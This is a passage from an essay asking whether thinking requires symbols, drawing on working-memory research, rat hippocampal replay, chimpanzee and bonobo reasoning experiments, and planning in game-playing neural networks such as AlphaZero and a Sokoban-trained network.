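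Wolff and colleagues did something similar in 2017 by flashing a bright, meaningless pattern on the screen. Participants' brain responses to the flash contained information about striped patterns they were still trying to remember. Both experiments work like sonar, which uses echoes to map a seabed that makes no sound of its own.

But neurons may still be firing to hold a memory that researchers cannot detect. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined activity of huge numbers of neurons and can miss weak firing in a few of them. In 2021, Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte reanalysed data from the flash experiments. Using more data or a different measure of brain rhythms, they could detect the supposedly silent memories before the flash. The flash may have made an active memory easier to read. This weakens the evidence from flashes more than the evidence from magnetic pulses, and it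 does not rule out synaptic storage. Recordings from single neurons do not settle the question either, because neurons that seem to fire steadily when researchers average many trials may fire in separate bursts on each one. The brain may well use both firing and synaptic storage.

### Is a synaptic trace a carrier?

A short-lived change in synapses is not a carrier in Lohmar's sense, because the person does not experience it and cannot produce it when the object is absent. Seeing the object causes the change, which fades unless something refreshes it. If such changes can preserve an item, then retaining it for a few seconds does not require a symbol.

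Sustained firing would not support Lohmar's argument much more. The monkey's neurons hold information about where the spot was, so they are a physical vehicle of the kind Egan describes. The monkey may also be picturing the spot, but the recordings do not show that it is. On either theory, the brain can retain information from an intuition for the first few seconds after it has passed, without the thinker having to produce a word or image.

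Nearly everyone accepts silent storage over longer periods. During the driver's phone calls, her memory of the brakes presumably depended on more lasting changes in her synapses. The dispute about the first few seconds therefore matters less to Lohmar's argument than it might seem, because the argument is stronger for using a content than for storing it.

Some evidence suggests that silent traces are of limited use here. In a 2019 study by Trübutschek and colleagues, a target flashed so faintly that participants often said they had not seen it. They then had to work out where it would be if rotated around the centre of the screen. Even for unseen targets, they did better than chance several seconds later. But while they were working out the answer, their brain activity resembled the activity that accompanies conscious processing, and it again contained information about the location. The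 researchers concluded that a silent trace can store a location, but the brain has to reactivate it to do anything with it.

This is close to a version of Lohmar's third step that applies only to use. A trace alone would be enough for retaining, while inferring and weighing would need an active state. But that state does not have to be a word or a picture, and the findings on aphantasia suggest that people may be able to produce such states without noticing them. Lohmar could still require that a thinker be able to call up the carrier, but drop the requirement that it appear in inner sense. Charlene could then compare her two sets of data using states that she can call up whenever she thinks about the lecture, even though she never observes them.

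## A rat choosing between paths

A rat cannot describe its thoughts, but researchers can often work out which place its brain is representing. They record from place cells, which are neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Each place cell fires mainly when the animal is in one or a few parts of a familiar environment. Suppose one cell fires at the start of a maze, another at the fork and a third at the end of the left arm. If they fire in that order while the rat is sitting at the start, the sequence corresponds to a run down the left arm that the rat is not making.

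Researchers record from many cells while the rat moves around, and a computer program learns which patterns of firing go with which locations. The program can then estimate a location from the firing alone. In *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan* (Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues, 2021), its typical error for a moving rat was under five centimetres. When the program places a motionless rat at the far end of an arm, researchers say that the rat is representing that place. Noise can also produce a location, so they check whether shuffled data would give the same result.

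### Replay in sleep

After a rat runs through a maze, its place cells may fire again in the same order while it sleeps or rests. This replay compresses a run into roughly a tenth of a second. It usually comes with a ripple, a short burst of fast electrical oscillation in the hippocampus.

Lohmar cites maze replays recorded by Matthew Wilson's group at MIT as evidence that other mammals daydream. He says that such animals often "visually replay" difficult situations from their past or future. But the recordings show only which places the rat's neural firing corresponds to and in what order, not whether the rat sees anything. *The recursive grammar of mental time travel*, a 2024 paper, counts replay among the processes that may refer to past or future events without the animal being aware of them as past or future.

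Sleep also makes it harder to treat replay as something the rat does. Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) point out in *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface* that producing these sequences does not seem to require intention if they occur during sleep. Replay therefore shows that a brain can reactivate a stored route when the animal is somewhere else, but Lohmar's thinker has to be able to do this when she needs the route.

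### Looking ahead at a fork

A rat that comes to a fork sometimes stops and looks back and forth. Psychologists in the 1930s named this behaviour vicarious trial and error, which implied that the rat was thinking about the future, according to Redish (2016) in *Vicarious trial and error*. Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, found activity that fits this description when they recorded from part of the hippocampus in rats making decisions on T-shaped mazes. The location decoded from this activity moved ahead of the rat, first down one path and then down the other. Johnson (2008) reported in his dissertation that such forward shifts were associated with looking back and forth and depended on the task and the rat's experience, so they are unlikely to be a fixed response to the sight of a fork.

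Rats may also represent both paths while running. In *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020) recorded 1,756 cells in 12 rats that had to choose between a left and a right arm with no signal to guide them. As a rat ran towards the fork, the cells' firing could switch between representing one arm and the other about every 125 milliseconds, in time with theta, a rhythm of the hippocampus. The team found 141 periods in which the switching continued for at least four cycles. When they compared these periods with shuffled cycles from the same recordings, 93 were unlikely to be due to chance. Single cells were also more likely to fire on every other cycle, as alternation requires, when the rat was approaching the fork than when it was returning.

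The decoded activity did not reliably predict which arm the rat would enter. This is only weak evidence that the rat wasn't weighing the two paths, because weighing them would involve representing both, just as a traveller choosing between two trains looks at both timetables. But the brain might represent every path ahead whenever a rat nears a fork, and decide by some other means. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2021) reports that slower patterns of firing did predict a rat's choice above chance, even on the stretch of maze that both routes share. These patterns could still be an effect of a decision the rat had already made.

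### Calling up a distant place

The rats in these studies did not have to represent anything in particular, but those in an experiment by Lai and colleagues did. A rat in a harness ran on top of a ball in front of a virtual arena, where a tall marker showed the location of the next drink. After about 40 minutes, the researchers had enough data to decode the rat's location from its place cells. They then disconnected the ball and moved the rat's view only to the locations they decoded from its brain activity. To reach the marker, the rat had to produce the firing pattern for the marker's location.

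Three rats succeeded, and a fourth failed. The successful rats' trips averaged 15.1 seconds, compared with 6.9 seconds on foot, partly because the decoding added a delay. The same trajectories would have taken much longer to reach randomly chosen goals, so the rats were not just wandering about in their mental maps. In a second task, the rat stayed at the centre of the arena and used its brain activity to move a virtual object to the marker, earning drinks for as long as the object touched it. On 34 of the 38 occasions when the rats left the ball still for at least eight seconds, they were guiding the object to the marker or holding it there.

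This comes close to Lohmar's condition that a thinker be able to produce the carrier. But although the rats were representing a place where they were not, they could see that place, the marker stayed in view throughout, and the display showed them the effect of their activity.

In *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) removed both aids. Six rats explored a Y-shaped maze and then had to stay near a port at its centre, where they could not see the ends of the arms. Whenever the decoder detected that a rat was representing the end of one particular arm, a tone sounded, and the rat could get milk by poking its nose into the port within three seconds. The target stayed the same for three days and then switched to the other arm. Only the tone and the milk indicated which arm was the target.

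Representations of the target were about twice as common as in earlier sessions in which the rats had earned milk by turning their heads. The difference was significant in five of the six rats. Representations of the near end of the same arm did not become more common. Depending on the rat, 65% to 75% of the detected events contained only the target or jumped straight to it from the rat's own location. If seeing the arm's entrance had prompted these events, the near end should have appeared first, but it seldom did.

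This is better evidence that an animal can produce a carrier when the object is absent, but it has a simpler explanation. Place cells for distant locations fire occasionally anyway, and the milk may have strengthened whatever activity came just before the tone, as food makes a pigeon peck more often. In that case, the rat's need for the place would not have caused the activity. The rats adjusted to new targets, but they had three days with each one. Each event was also very short, since the decoder averaged over only 30 milliseconds.

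A stricter test would change the target every day. The rat might first find food at the end of one arm and nothing at the end of the other, then earn milk by representing the empty end. The empty end is the better target because rats tend to replay places where they have found food. If trained rats represented the correct end before the day's first tone, they would be using what they learned that morning to produce the right carrier. We still wouldn't know whether anything appeared to them. Their state would count the same as the brain states of people with aphantasia who try to visualize a pattern and report seeing nothing.

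### Does replay guide the next choice?

The alternation that Kay and colleagues found happens while rats are moving. Replay during ripples happens mostly when they stand still, often while eating, and may have a different function. In *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018) found support for replay having a role in both maintaining memories and making decisions, but also noted apparent inconsistencies in the data.

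Gillespie and colleagues then designed a task to separate the two. In each trial, one of four trained rats started at a home port, waited 2 to 20 seconds at a central port, and then chose one of eight arms. Only one arm held a large reward, and the researchers moved it to another arm without warning after the rat had collected it 4 to 15 times. The rats therefore had plenty of time for replay before each choice and good reason to plan.

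The rats were most likely to replay the arm that had held the reward in the previous round, and did not consistently replay the arm they were about to choose. While they were looking for the new location, the previously rewarded arm made up about a fifth of their replays of distant places before a choice. They kept replaying it for at least two more rounds, although they stopped favouring it in their behaviour within a few trials.

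Rats that replayed the old arm were neither more nor less likely to go there. They also replayed the correct arm no less often before mistakes than before correct choices. A statistical model that used the replays to distinguish correct choices from errors did little or no better than chance. These results don't support the possible defense of planning that the rats were considering the old arm in order to reject it.

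Gillespie and colleagues concluded that replay helps to store memories, particularly of places where the rat was rewarded and places it has not visited recently. Lyon (2021) quotes Loren Frank, a senior member of the team, who sees no evidence that replay affects the next trial in these tasks. Lyon adds that replay may still help with planning by updating a map that the animal uses later. Consistent with this idea, Papale, Zielinski and colleagues had earlier found that when rats had more ripples at the reward site, they spent less time looking back and forth at the next choice point, perhaps because they had less to work out.

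Replay can easily look like deliberation. In another study, *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* (2023), rats learned to avoid an arm where they received a shock. Most of their replays occurred at the main reward site between trials, not at the choice point. On two trials where the researchers gave it no choice of arm, one rat replayed the shock arm and then the safe arm just before entering an arm, which looks like a comparison of two options.

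More recent work gives partial renewed support to the link with decisions. *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays* (2025) reports that after the reward at one of two sites changed, the replays that occurred while rats were eating predicted their future choices. This fits the idea that the rat updates a map for later use. The new reward could also have changed both the replays and the choices, without either affecting the other.

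Researchers can study this by disrupting replay. In *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* (2026), four rats that already knew one set of associations learned some new ones. During the sleep and rest that followed, a device delivered an electrical pulse whenever it detected the start of a ripple. The pulses interfered with the fast learning that earlier knowledge normally makes possible. This is good evidence that activity during ripples helps rats learn, but it does not show that rats use replay to decide at a fork, because the pulses came during sleep and rest.

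Disrupting ripples just before a choice would be more relevant, but a negative result would be hard to interpret. Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, found that replay can occur without ripples, so a rat that still chose well might have used replays that the device had missed. A better experiment would interrupt only activity that represents the left arm and test whether the rat then became less likely to take sensible left turns. This may be feasible, because the decoder that Coulter and colleagues used produced a new estimate every six milliseconds. Look-ahead is easier to test this way in artificial networks, because researchers can change any internal state.

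### Retaining a place, weighing two paths

The evidence is strongest for retaining. Coulter's rats returned to the same target over nine sessions, and Gillespie's rats kept replaying an arm that no longer held food. Place cells, like maps, can also distinguish two arms that look the same.

But retaining a place is different from retaining an object, which somebody may move. *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* describes rats whose place cells fired differently at the start of a maze depending on the route they were about to take, even when two routes led to the same goal. The cells may therefore represent something closer to "up the middle and then left" than to "where the food is".

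The alternation at the fork gives the rat two options to weigh before it enters either arm. Showing that the rat weighs them also requires evidence that it has a measure of how good each option is and that the comparison affects its choice. In Lohmar's theory, feelings provide this measure. Place cells indicate where a path goes but not how much the rat wants what is there, so researchers would also need to find activity that changes with the size of the reward as each arm is represented. If they reduced the reward in the left arm and then switched off that activity, a rat that had been weighing its options should go left more often than the smaller reward justifies.

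### New routes and inference

The sequences that could count as inference are mainly those for routes the rat has never taken. Gillespie and colleagues cite a study in which rats replayed unused shortcuts between familiar locations. *Wandering tales* describes rats that had explored 36 locations in an open area and knew which one held a reward. They could return to it from random starting points by routes they had not travelled before.

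A new route can be made up of parts of old ones. If a rat has often run from the door to the fork, and from the fork to the food, its cells for the fork may be linked to the cells for both runs. Activity that starts at the door could then carry on to the food, even if the rat has never made the whole journey. Similarly, a new diagonal route across the open area could be a chain of short steps between neighbouring places. Diekmann and Cheng (2023), in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, propose a partly random replay mechanism that favours strong or similar experiences and avoids returning to recent ones. It does not need a goal or a question to answer. Pfeiffer (2018), in *The content of hippocampal “replay”*, also takes seriously the possibility that replay merely reflects existing networks.

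Bees may do something harder to explain by joining routes. Gallistel (2011), in *Prelinguistic Thought*, describes an experiment in which bees regularly visited one food source and learned about a second from another bee's dance, which indicates direction and distance. When they found the first source empty, some flew directly from it to the second, provided that the angle between the two sources, as seen from the hive, was small enough. They had never flown to the second source, so they had no learned route to extend. Their direction depended on two separate facts, the location of each source relative to the hive, and should have changed if either had been different.

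Gallistel thinks that this calculation takes symbols, arranged in the bee's memory as a map. A critic could accept that the bee makes the calculation but deny that it thinks, since a navigation device also combines directions and distances. But the bees meet the condition that a conclusion should depend on its premises. Being new is not enough for a rat's shortcut to meet that condition.

A maze could test rats in a similar way. In one room, food would always be in exactly one of two arms. In another, each arm might or might not contain food, regardless of the other. Once the rats had learned both rules, a researcher would show them an empty left arm and bring them back to the start. In the first room the food must then be on the right, but in the second the right arm might also be empty. If a rat's place cells represented the right arm more often only in the first room, and interrupting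 that activity made the rat less likely to go there, the rat would be using the rule to draw a conclusion. Joining up learned routes would not explain the difference, because the routes would be the same in both rooms.

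## Chimpanzees with and without learned symbols

Researchers have given apes a test much like the one proposed above for rats, with cups instead of maze arms. Most of these apes have never learned a symbol, but a few others have learned numerals, tokens or lexigrams (keyboard figures that stand for words). Comparing the two groups may show whether an external symbol makes some thinking possible or only makes it easier, a question that also arises about the written steps of language models. But symbol-trained apes have usually also spent years in close contact with people, which may have changed how they think.

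### Two cups and four

In the two-cup task, an experimenter hides food behind a screen, under either cup A or cup B, then shows the ape that A is empty. An ape that chooses B may have reasoned that the food is under A or B, is not under A, and is therefore under B. Logicians call this a disjunctive syllogism. *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* (Jones and Call, 2025) lists monkeys, dogs, songbirds and children under two among those that have passed similar tests.

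An ape could also pass by avoiding the empty cup and taking whatever is left. Josep Call tested this explanation by adding a third cup, which stood untouched in plain view. He hid food under one of the other two, removed one of that pair and let the ape choose between the remaining cups. An ape that only avoided the empty cup would have no reason to prefer either. When the removed cup was empty, the apes preferred the other cup in the pair. When the removed cup had held the food, they showed no preference, which makes sense because no food was left.

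Brian Leahy and Susan Carey doubt that even this shows an ape considering two possibilities. An ape with a full representation of possibility would mark each cup as a place where the food might be. But an ape could do the same thing with a minimal representation, by imagining the food in one cup and treating that guess as a fact. If that cup turns out to be empty, the ape guesses again, and only one other cup is left. Leahy and Carey think that apes and young children have only the minimal representation, and that children need to learn the language of possibility, such as the word "maybe", to acquire the full one.

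The four-cup task, which Carey and Shilpa Mody used with children, can distinguish the two. The experimenter hides one sticker under one of two cups on the left and another under one of two cups on the right, then shows the child that one of the left-hand cups is empty. The other left-hand cup must now contain a sticker, while each cup on the right has a 50% chance of containing one. A child who makes this inference should always take the remaining cup on the left. A child who picked at random from the three remaining cups would take it a third of the time. A guesser settles on one cup in each pair and treats both guesses as facts, so she would take it half the time.

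Children start to pass at two and a half or three, depending on the study. In an experiment by Jan Engelmann's team that Jones and Call describe, chimpanzees took the cup that was certain to hold food on 48% of trials, which is close to chance. They did no better with three cups, choosing the certain one 51% of the time. Chimpanzees in another study chose it 44% of the time.

In a second kind of trial in the four-cup task, the experimenter reveals the food under one cup and takes it away. That cup's partner must be empty, so the right response is to switch to the other pair. Children don't do this reliably until about five, but the chimpanzees switched on 85% of trials, compared with 67% expected by chance. Engelmann's team concluded that chimpanzees adjust the odds for each cup as they learn more but give no special status to certainty. The results fit this conclusion fairly well, because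 the chimpanzees beat chance by a similar margin on both kinds of trial.

Jones and Call gave the task to 19 apes of four species. In the version closest to the children's, the apes left the pair on 60% of trials when the revealed cup was empty and they should have stayed, and on 69% when it held food and they should have left. The six chimpanzees in the group hardly distinguished between the two cases. A five-year-old orangutan did much better in another version, in which she chose the first cup herself. She switched pairs on 8% of trials after finding nothing and on about 90% after finding food.

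She might have been following a rule to stay with a pair after a failure and switch pairs after a success. To test this, Jones and Call sometimes hid both pieces of food under the same pair, where the rule gives the wrong answer. They tested the nine most successful apes and six chimpanzees from another zoo. On the remaining ordinary trials, neither group's choices depended reliably on what the first cup had held. Jones and Call conclude that the four-cup task is beyond great apes, though they admit that mixing two kinds of trial may have overloaded the animals. They suggest giving one trial per session, with a better reward.

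### Betting on a guess

With four cups, an ape also has to keep track of two pieces of food at once. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, avoided this by using two cups and one grape. After a chimpanzee chose a cup, the experimenter offered it half a grape in place of the cup's contents. A chimpanzee that treats its guess as a fact should refuse the offer. Nine chimpanzees accepted it 11% of the time on average when they had seen where the grape went, and 53% of the time when a screen had blocked their view.

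The screen itself may have made the chimpanzees cautious, so the next experiment used it every time. The grape was behind the screen, under either the only cup or one of two. The chimpanzees accepted the half grape 11% of the time with one cup and 37% with two. This difference is hard to explain if they simply imagined the grape in one place and believed it was there.

In a later experiment, the experimenter lifted the cup the chimpanzee had not chosen. If that cup was empty, the grape had to be under the chosen one, and the chimpanzees took the half grape only 13% of the time. If it contained the grape, they took the half grape 71% of the time. The experimenter pretended to remove a grape even from empty cups, so that the movement gave no clue, and put the half grape in a new position. Six of the nine chimpanzees reliably adjusted their choices correctly. In an earlier version without these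 precautions, the group's result was not significant, although one chimpanzee, Velu, was right on all 24 trials.

Avoiding an empty cup cannot explain the later result, because the chimpanzees could no longer choose the lifted cup. But a chimpanzee that was only guessing could have produced the same result by keeping its first guess until the grape appeared somewhere else. The evidence against guessing comes from the first two experiments, in which the chimpanzees hedged even though nothing had contradicted their first guess. Jones and Call also point out that the animals may only have adjusted their estimate of how likely the grape was to be under their cup, without deducing that it must be there.

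Leahy and Carey's account faces other difficulties. *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* raises the objection that nobody can guess among alternatives without first representing them. Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda (2024), in *A Continuity in Logical Development*, found that 36 children aged about two and three used exclusion to learn new words, to learn facts about a person and to work out who had won a race. The children had little experience with words for logical relations, so at least this kind of reasoning probably does not require learning such words first.

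Jones and Call conclude that an animal can solve a disjunctive syllogism without language, and Bermúdez would accept this conclusion. The chimpanzees' choices also fit Lohmar's wordless "or", but the experiments don't show whether the animals pictured the grape under either cup.

### Preparing for two outcomes

To weigh possible futures, a thinker must represent something that has not happened yet. In 2006, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that bonobos and orangutans would choose a suitable tool, carry it away and bring it back an hour later to get food from a device. The apes also succeeded after 14 hours, and they did not need to see the device when they chose the tool. The study did not test chimpanzees. This is good evidence that apes can prepare for a later need, but the tool had one expected use, so they did not have to compare two futures.

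Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf designed the forked-tube task to test for this. An experimenter drops a reward into an upside-down Y-shaped tube, and it may fall out of either exit. Only someone who covers both exits can be sure of catching it. According to *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, four-year-olds cover both on the first trial and keep doing so, while two-year-olds rarely cover both at first. In *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024) report that five of the 14 apes and monkeys they had tested covered both exits at some point, including three of the five chimpanzees. The five animals that covered both exits all went back to covering one.

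Covering two exits may be awkward for a chimpanzee. Lambert and Osvath (2018), in *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes*, tested this by dropping two rewards at once through two parallel tubes. The chimpanzees covered both tubes on 24.4% of these trials, but on only 3.4% when a single reward could come from either tube. Redshaw and Suddendorf infer that the difficulty was at least partly mental. But even when two rewards were certain to fall, the chimpanzees failed to cover both tubes on about three-quarters of trials, so covering only one exit is weak evidence that a chimpanzee expects only one outcome.

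Other tasks use more natural movements. Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2021), in *Chimpanzees consider alternative possibilities*, hid a piece of apple in one of two boxes connected by a rope. A chimpanzee could reach both boxes by pulling both ends of the rope, but pulling only one end put the other box permanently out of reach. Nine chimpanzees pulled both ends more often when they had not seen where the apple went. They were less likely to open the second box if they had found food in the first, so they probably did not expect food in both. However, Jones and Call note that the animals may have kept both boxes within reach to look inside, without imagining either outcome beforehand.

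In *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes* (2023), Engelmann and colleagues placed two pieces of food on separate tilting platforms. A human competitor dropped a stone through a tube to tip one platform, and a chimpanzee could save the food by holding that platform steady. The fifteen chimpanzees held both platforms on 73% of trials when the tube was forked and the stone could hit either one, and on 49% when the tube had a single exit and they needed to hold only one.

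Redshaw and Suddendorf object that the chimpanzees may have held both platforms because they wanted both pieces of food. A tube end above each platform could have drawn attention to the second piece, which would explain the difference between the conditions. They also calculate that on the first trial, eight chimpanzees held both platforms with the forked tube and seven with the single one. In *Invited Reply*, Engelmann and colleagues accept that attention may have played a part but point out that the boxes and rope did not differ in this way between conditions.

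In *Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually-exclusive possibilities and collective context strengthens this behavior*, Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues (2026) again had chimpanzees catch food from a tube, this time one shaped like an upside-down U, with its ends 60 centimetres apart and close to the ground. Tested alone, 11 of 21 chimpanzees covered both ends at least once in their first 18 trials. Four did so on at least half of the trials and one on all 18. After a series of trials in pairs, the chimpanzees were tested alone again, and eight covered both ends on at least half of the trials. The awkwardness of the earlier apparatus therefore probably explains some of the previous failures.

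Warren and colleagues concede that a chimpanzee might put a hand under each end of the tube just because food comes out there, without considering the path of the next piece. Such a chimpanzee should still use both hands when it can see that one side is blocked, while a chimpanzee that is preparing for two possible outcomes should use only one hand.

Redshaw and Suddendorf allow for an intermediate case, in which animals might represent both outcomes without representing that only one can happen. The rats in which Kay and colleagues found alternating activity for two maze arms may be an example. Such an animal could weigh its options up to a point. It could prepare for food on the left and on the right, but it would have no reason to abandon one preparation when the food appeared on the other side.

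### Changing their minds

Some philosophers treat weighing evidence, as distinct from weighing future events, as the mark of real thought. In *Animal Thought*, Danón (2026) explains that definitions of thinking range from almost any cognitive process to the ability to reflect on one's thoughts and correct them. A recent series of experiments tests whether chimpanzees meet something close to the most demanding definition.

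In these experiments, chimpanzees received a clue that food was in one box. Hearing a noise when an experimenter shook the box was a weak clue, and seeing the contents was a strong one. The chimpanzees then received a stronger or weaker clue about a second box (University of St Andrews, *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs*, 2025). *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, by Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), reports that the animals changed their choice when the new clue was stronger and kept it when the new clue was weaker. A chimpanzee that always followed the latest clue would have changed both times. According to SciTechDaily, the researchers also used computer models to rule out the possibility that the chimpanzees were simply following the latest or most obvious clue.

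A chimpanzee could produce these results without reflection, by keeping something like a score for each box, with sight adding more to it than sound, and choosing the box with the higher score. Schleihauf therefore puts more weight on the fifth experiment, in which the researchers undermined a clue they had already given. Someone who believes a box contains food because it rattled should lose confidence on finding a stone inside, since the stone may have made the noise, but not on finding a leaf. Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that the chimpanzees changed their minds when the reason for their belief was undermined, which she considers evidence that they know why they hold it.

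This challenges Bermúdez's claim that a creature without words cannot ask whether its evidence is good. He could answer that the chimpanzee is reconsidering where the food is, and is thinking about noises and stones, not about its own belief. But the chimpanzee must still have remembered which clue its belief came from, and a score for each box would not include that information. The animals seem to have done this without a learned symbol for the clue.

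### Sweets and numerals

The clearest case of a symbol improving an ape's choices comes from an experiment that Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson published in 1995. A chimpanzee pointed to one of two dishes, each holding one to six sweets. The chosen dish went to another chimpanzee, and the one that had pointed received the other dish, so it had to point to the smaller amount to get more sweets. Neither of the two chimpanzees tested could do this consistently, and both tended to point to the larger amount.

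The researchers then replaced the sweets with Arabic numerals, which the chooser already understood, and she immediately began pointing to the smaller number. In 1996, Boysen and her colleagues reported the same change in five number-trained chimpanzees. Each animal served as its own comparison, so differences in upbringing cannot explain why it did better with numerals.

The speed of the change suggests that the numerals removed a distraction, since a "6" shows the quantity without the sight and smell of six sweets. If the chimpanzees had not yet understood that they would receive the other dish, they should have needed time to learn this with numerals too. Apparently they could tell which amount was larger and knew what would happen when they pointed, but could not stop themselves from reaching for the bigger pile.

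An experimenter could use pebbles to separate the effect of a symbol from the effect of hiding the food. A chimpanzee can see that six pebbles match six sweets in number without learning a convention. If it pointed to the smaller pile of pebbles as readily as to the smaller numeral, the absence of food would be enough to explain its success. Some apes have since learned to point to the smaller of two visible amounts of food, so numerals are not necessary for success. In 2008, Jana Uher and Josep Call studied how well this skill transfers to new quantities.

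The experiment also shows a weakness in Lohmar's scenic thinking. In his banana scene, desire is part of the weighing, but in the experiment desire seems to have prevented the weighing. Neutral symbols let the chimpanzee compare two amounts without being drawn to one of them, so a carrier that does not resemble its object may have an advantage over a vivid image.

But the numeral was not a carrier in Lohmar's sense, because the experimenter put it in front of the chimpanzee, which only had to point. It worked more like the mark that Hobbes's sailors left on their rock. A chimpanzee that looked at two piles of sweets, thought of the two numerals and then pointed to the smaller pile would be producing its own symbols. The chimpanzees' trouble with real sweets suggests that they could not do this, or at least did not.

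### Tokens for sameness

Tokens may do more than remove a distraction. In one task, a chimpanzee sees a pair of identical objects, such as two cups, and has to choose between two other pairs, such as two identical shoes, or a lock and a pencil. Neither pair contains a cup, so the chimpanzee can choose correctly only by noticing that the two shoes have the same relation to each other as the two cups. This simple form of analogy is called matching relations between relations.

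For some time, only chimpanzees with language training had passed the test. In 1997, Roger Thompson, David Oden and Sarah Boysen reported that three chimpanzees without such training had also passed. These three had learned to use tokens, and they did as well as Sarah, a chimpanzee with a long history of language training. They received the same reward whether or not they were right, so they did not learn the answers from the test itself. Thompson and his colleagues concluded that success depended on experience with arbitrary tokens consistently paired with abstract relations.

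A token could help by giving the chimpanzee an object that stands for a relation. If one token goes with every identical pair, the chimpanzee can think of that token when it sees the cups and again when it sees the shoes, and then only has to match a token to a token. This is closer to Lohmar's argument than the numerals are, because the token was not on the table during the test and the chimpanzee would have had to bring it to mind. However, nobody observed this happening. The training may instead have taught the animals to pay attention to sameness, in which case the tokens helped them learn but played no part in the later matching.

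Joël Fagot and Thompson reported in 2011 that 6 of 29 baboons learned to match relations without tokens, though only after many thousands of trials. If baboons can do it, chimpanzees probably don't need tokens either, but the tokens may save them a lot of practice.

### Kanzi's imaginary juice

Kanzi was a bonobo who communicated with lexigrams and understood much spoken English. Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* (2026) describes how Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye tested whether he could track an imaginary object. They first showed him a bottle of juice and an empty bottle, and he pointed to the juice on all 18 trials. Then an experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two transparent cups, then pretended to pour one cup back. When asked where the juice was, Kanzi pointed to the cup that still held pretend juice 68% of the time. He received no reward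 or feedback.

A second experiment tested whether he believed the cups contained real juice. He could choose between a cup of real juice and one into which the experimenter had only pretended to pour some. He mostly chose the real juice, which he would have had no reason to do if he believed both cups were full. A simpler explanation of the first result is that he had learned from real drinks to avoid a cup that someone has just tipped out. But it would be strange to apply this rule to cups he could see were empty, unless he was going along with the pretence.

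Antonio Osuna Mascaró, who studies animal cognition, called this some of the clearest experimental evidence so far that another species can represent something apart from what is really there (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026). The psychologist Paul Harris was more cautious, telling Live Science that two-year-olds routinely pretend to drink from empty cups, whereas Kanzi only followed someone else's pretence.

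The test required Kanzi to remember where the imaginary juice was and update this when the experimenter emptied a cup, but not to weigh any options. No lexigram or other mark showed him where the juice was, so he must have kept track of it some other way. Bastos and Krupenye describe him as lexigram-trained, but their experiments do not show whether the training gave him this ability. A young wild chimpanzee in Guinea once put a discarded leaf cushion on its head. This may have been pretend play by an ape that knew no symbols, but a single observation is open to other explanations.

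Kanzi died in March 2025, and Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026) reports that researchers hope to test other apes, including some without his training. If those apes fail, the reason could be that they lack symbols or that they have never seen anyone pretend to pour a drink. The most useful comparison would be with an ape that had grown up among people and taken part in pretend tea parties, as Kanzi did, but had never learned a lexigram.

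## Networks that plan in board positions and pictures

Engineers know what went into a chess program, whereas nobody knows exactly what Kanzi learned from living among people. Several game-playing networks have never processed a word, yet they choose moves whose results come much later in the game. If one of them weighs its options, then weighing options does not require anything like a word. Researchers can also read and change every number inside a network, which allows interventions that are not yet possible in a rat at a fork in a maze.

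### Search programs

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, combines a neural network with a search program. So does Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. The search program picks a promising move, uses the rules to generate the resulting position, and passes it to the network. It repeats this many times, building a tree of possible games. Estimates from deep in the tree change how it ranks the moves available in the current position. Once it has made a move, it can discard the branches that the move rules out.

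Such a program keeps track of positions that are not on the board, works out what follows from them and compares them. It can generate a position whenever it needs one, so its carriers are producible. Its estimate of the chance of winning plays the role that Lohmar gives to feelings, with the advantage of scoring every option on the same scale.

Lohmar could object that the designers supplied all of this. They chose how to encode a position, programmed the rules of chess and decided when the program should generate a new position. A thinker can get its carrier from others, as children do when they learn English, but Lohmar also wants the thinker to give the carrier its meaning. In AlphaZero, the designers' code determines which numbers stand for a knight on g6, and the network learns only which moves look promising and how good a position is.

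Other systems learn more of this themselves. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives MuZero as an example of a conventional planner. MuZero runs a search much like AlphaZero's, but on a learned model of the game. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes the Dreamer systems, which learn a compact model of a visual world and then practise entirely on imagined sequences of events. One version mastered more than 150 tasks. Dreamer's practice resembles what the man in Lohmar's example does when he replays an encounter until he finds a better response. However, Dreamer imagines these sequences during training, on a schedule that engineers set, and can later act from trained habit without imagining anything.

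### A plan inside a Sokoban network

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there and may make the level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on this puzzle using only rewards, without a search program or a built-in model of what its moves would do. The network is recurrent, so its hidden activity carries over from one move to the next. It solved 99% of levels it had not seen before. With seven boxes instead of the usual four, its performance dropped by only 3.5%.

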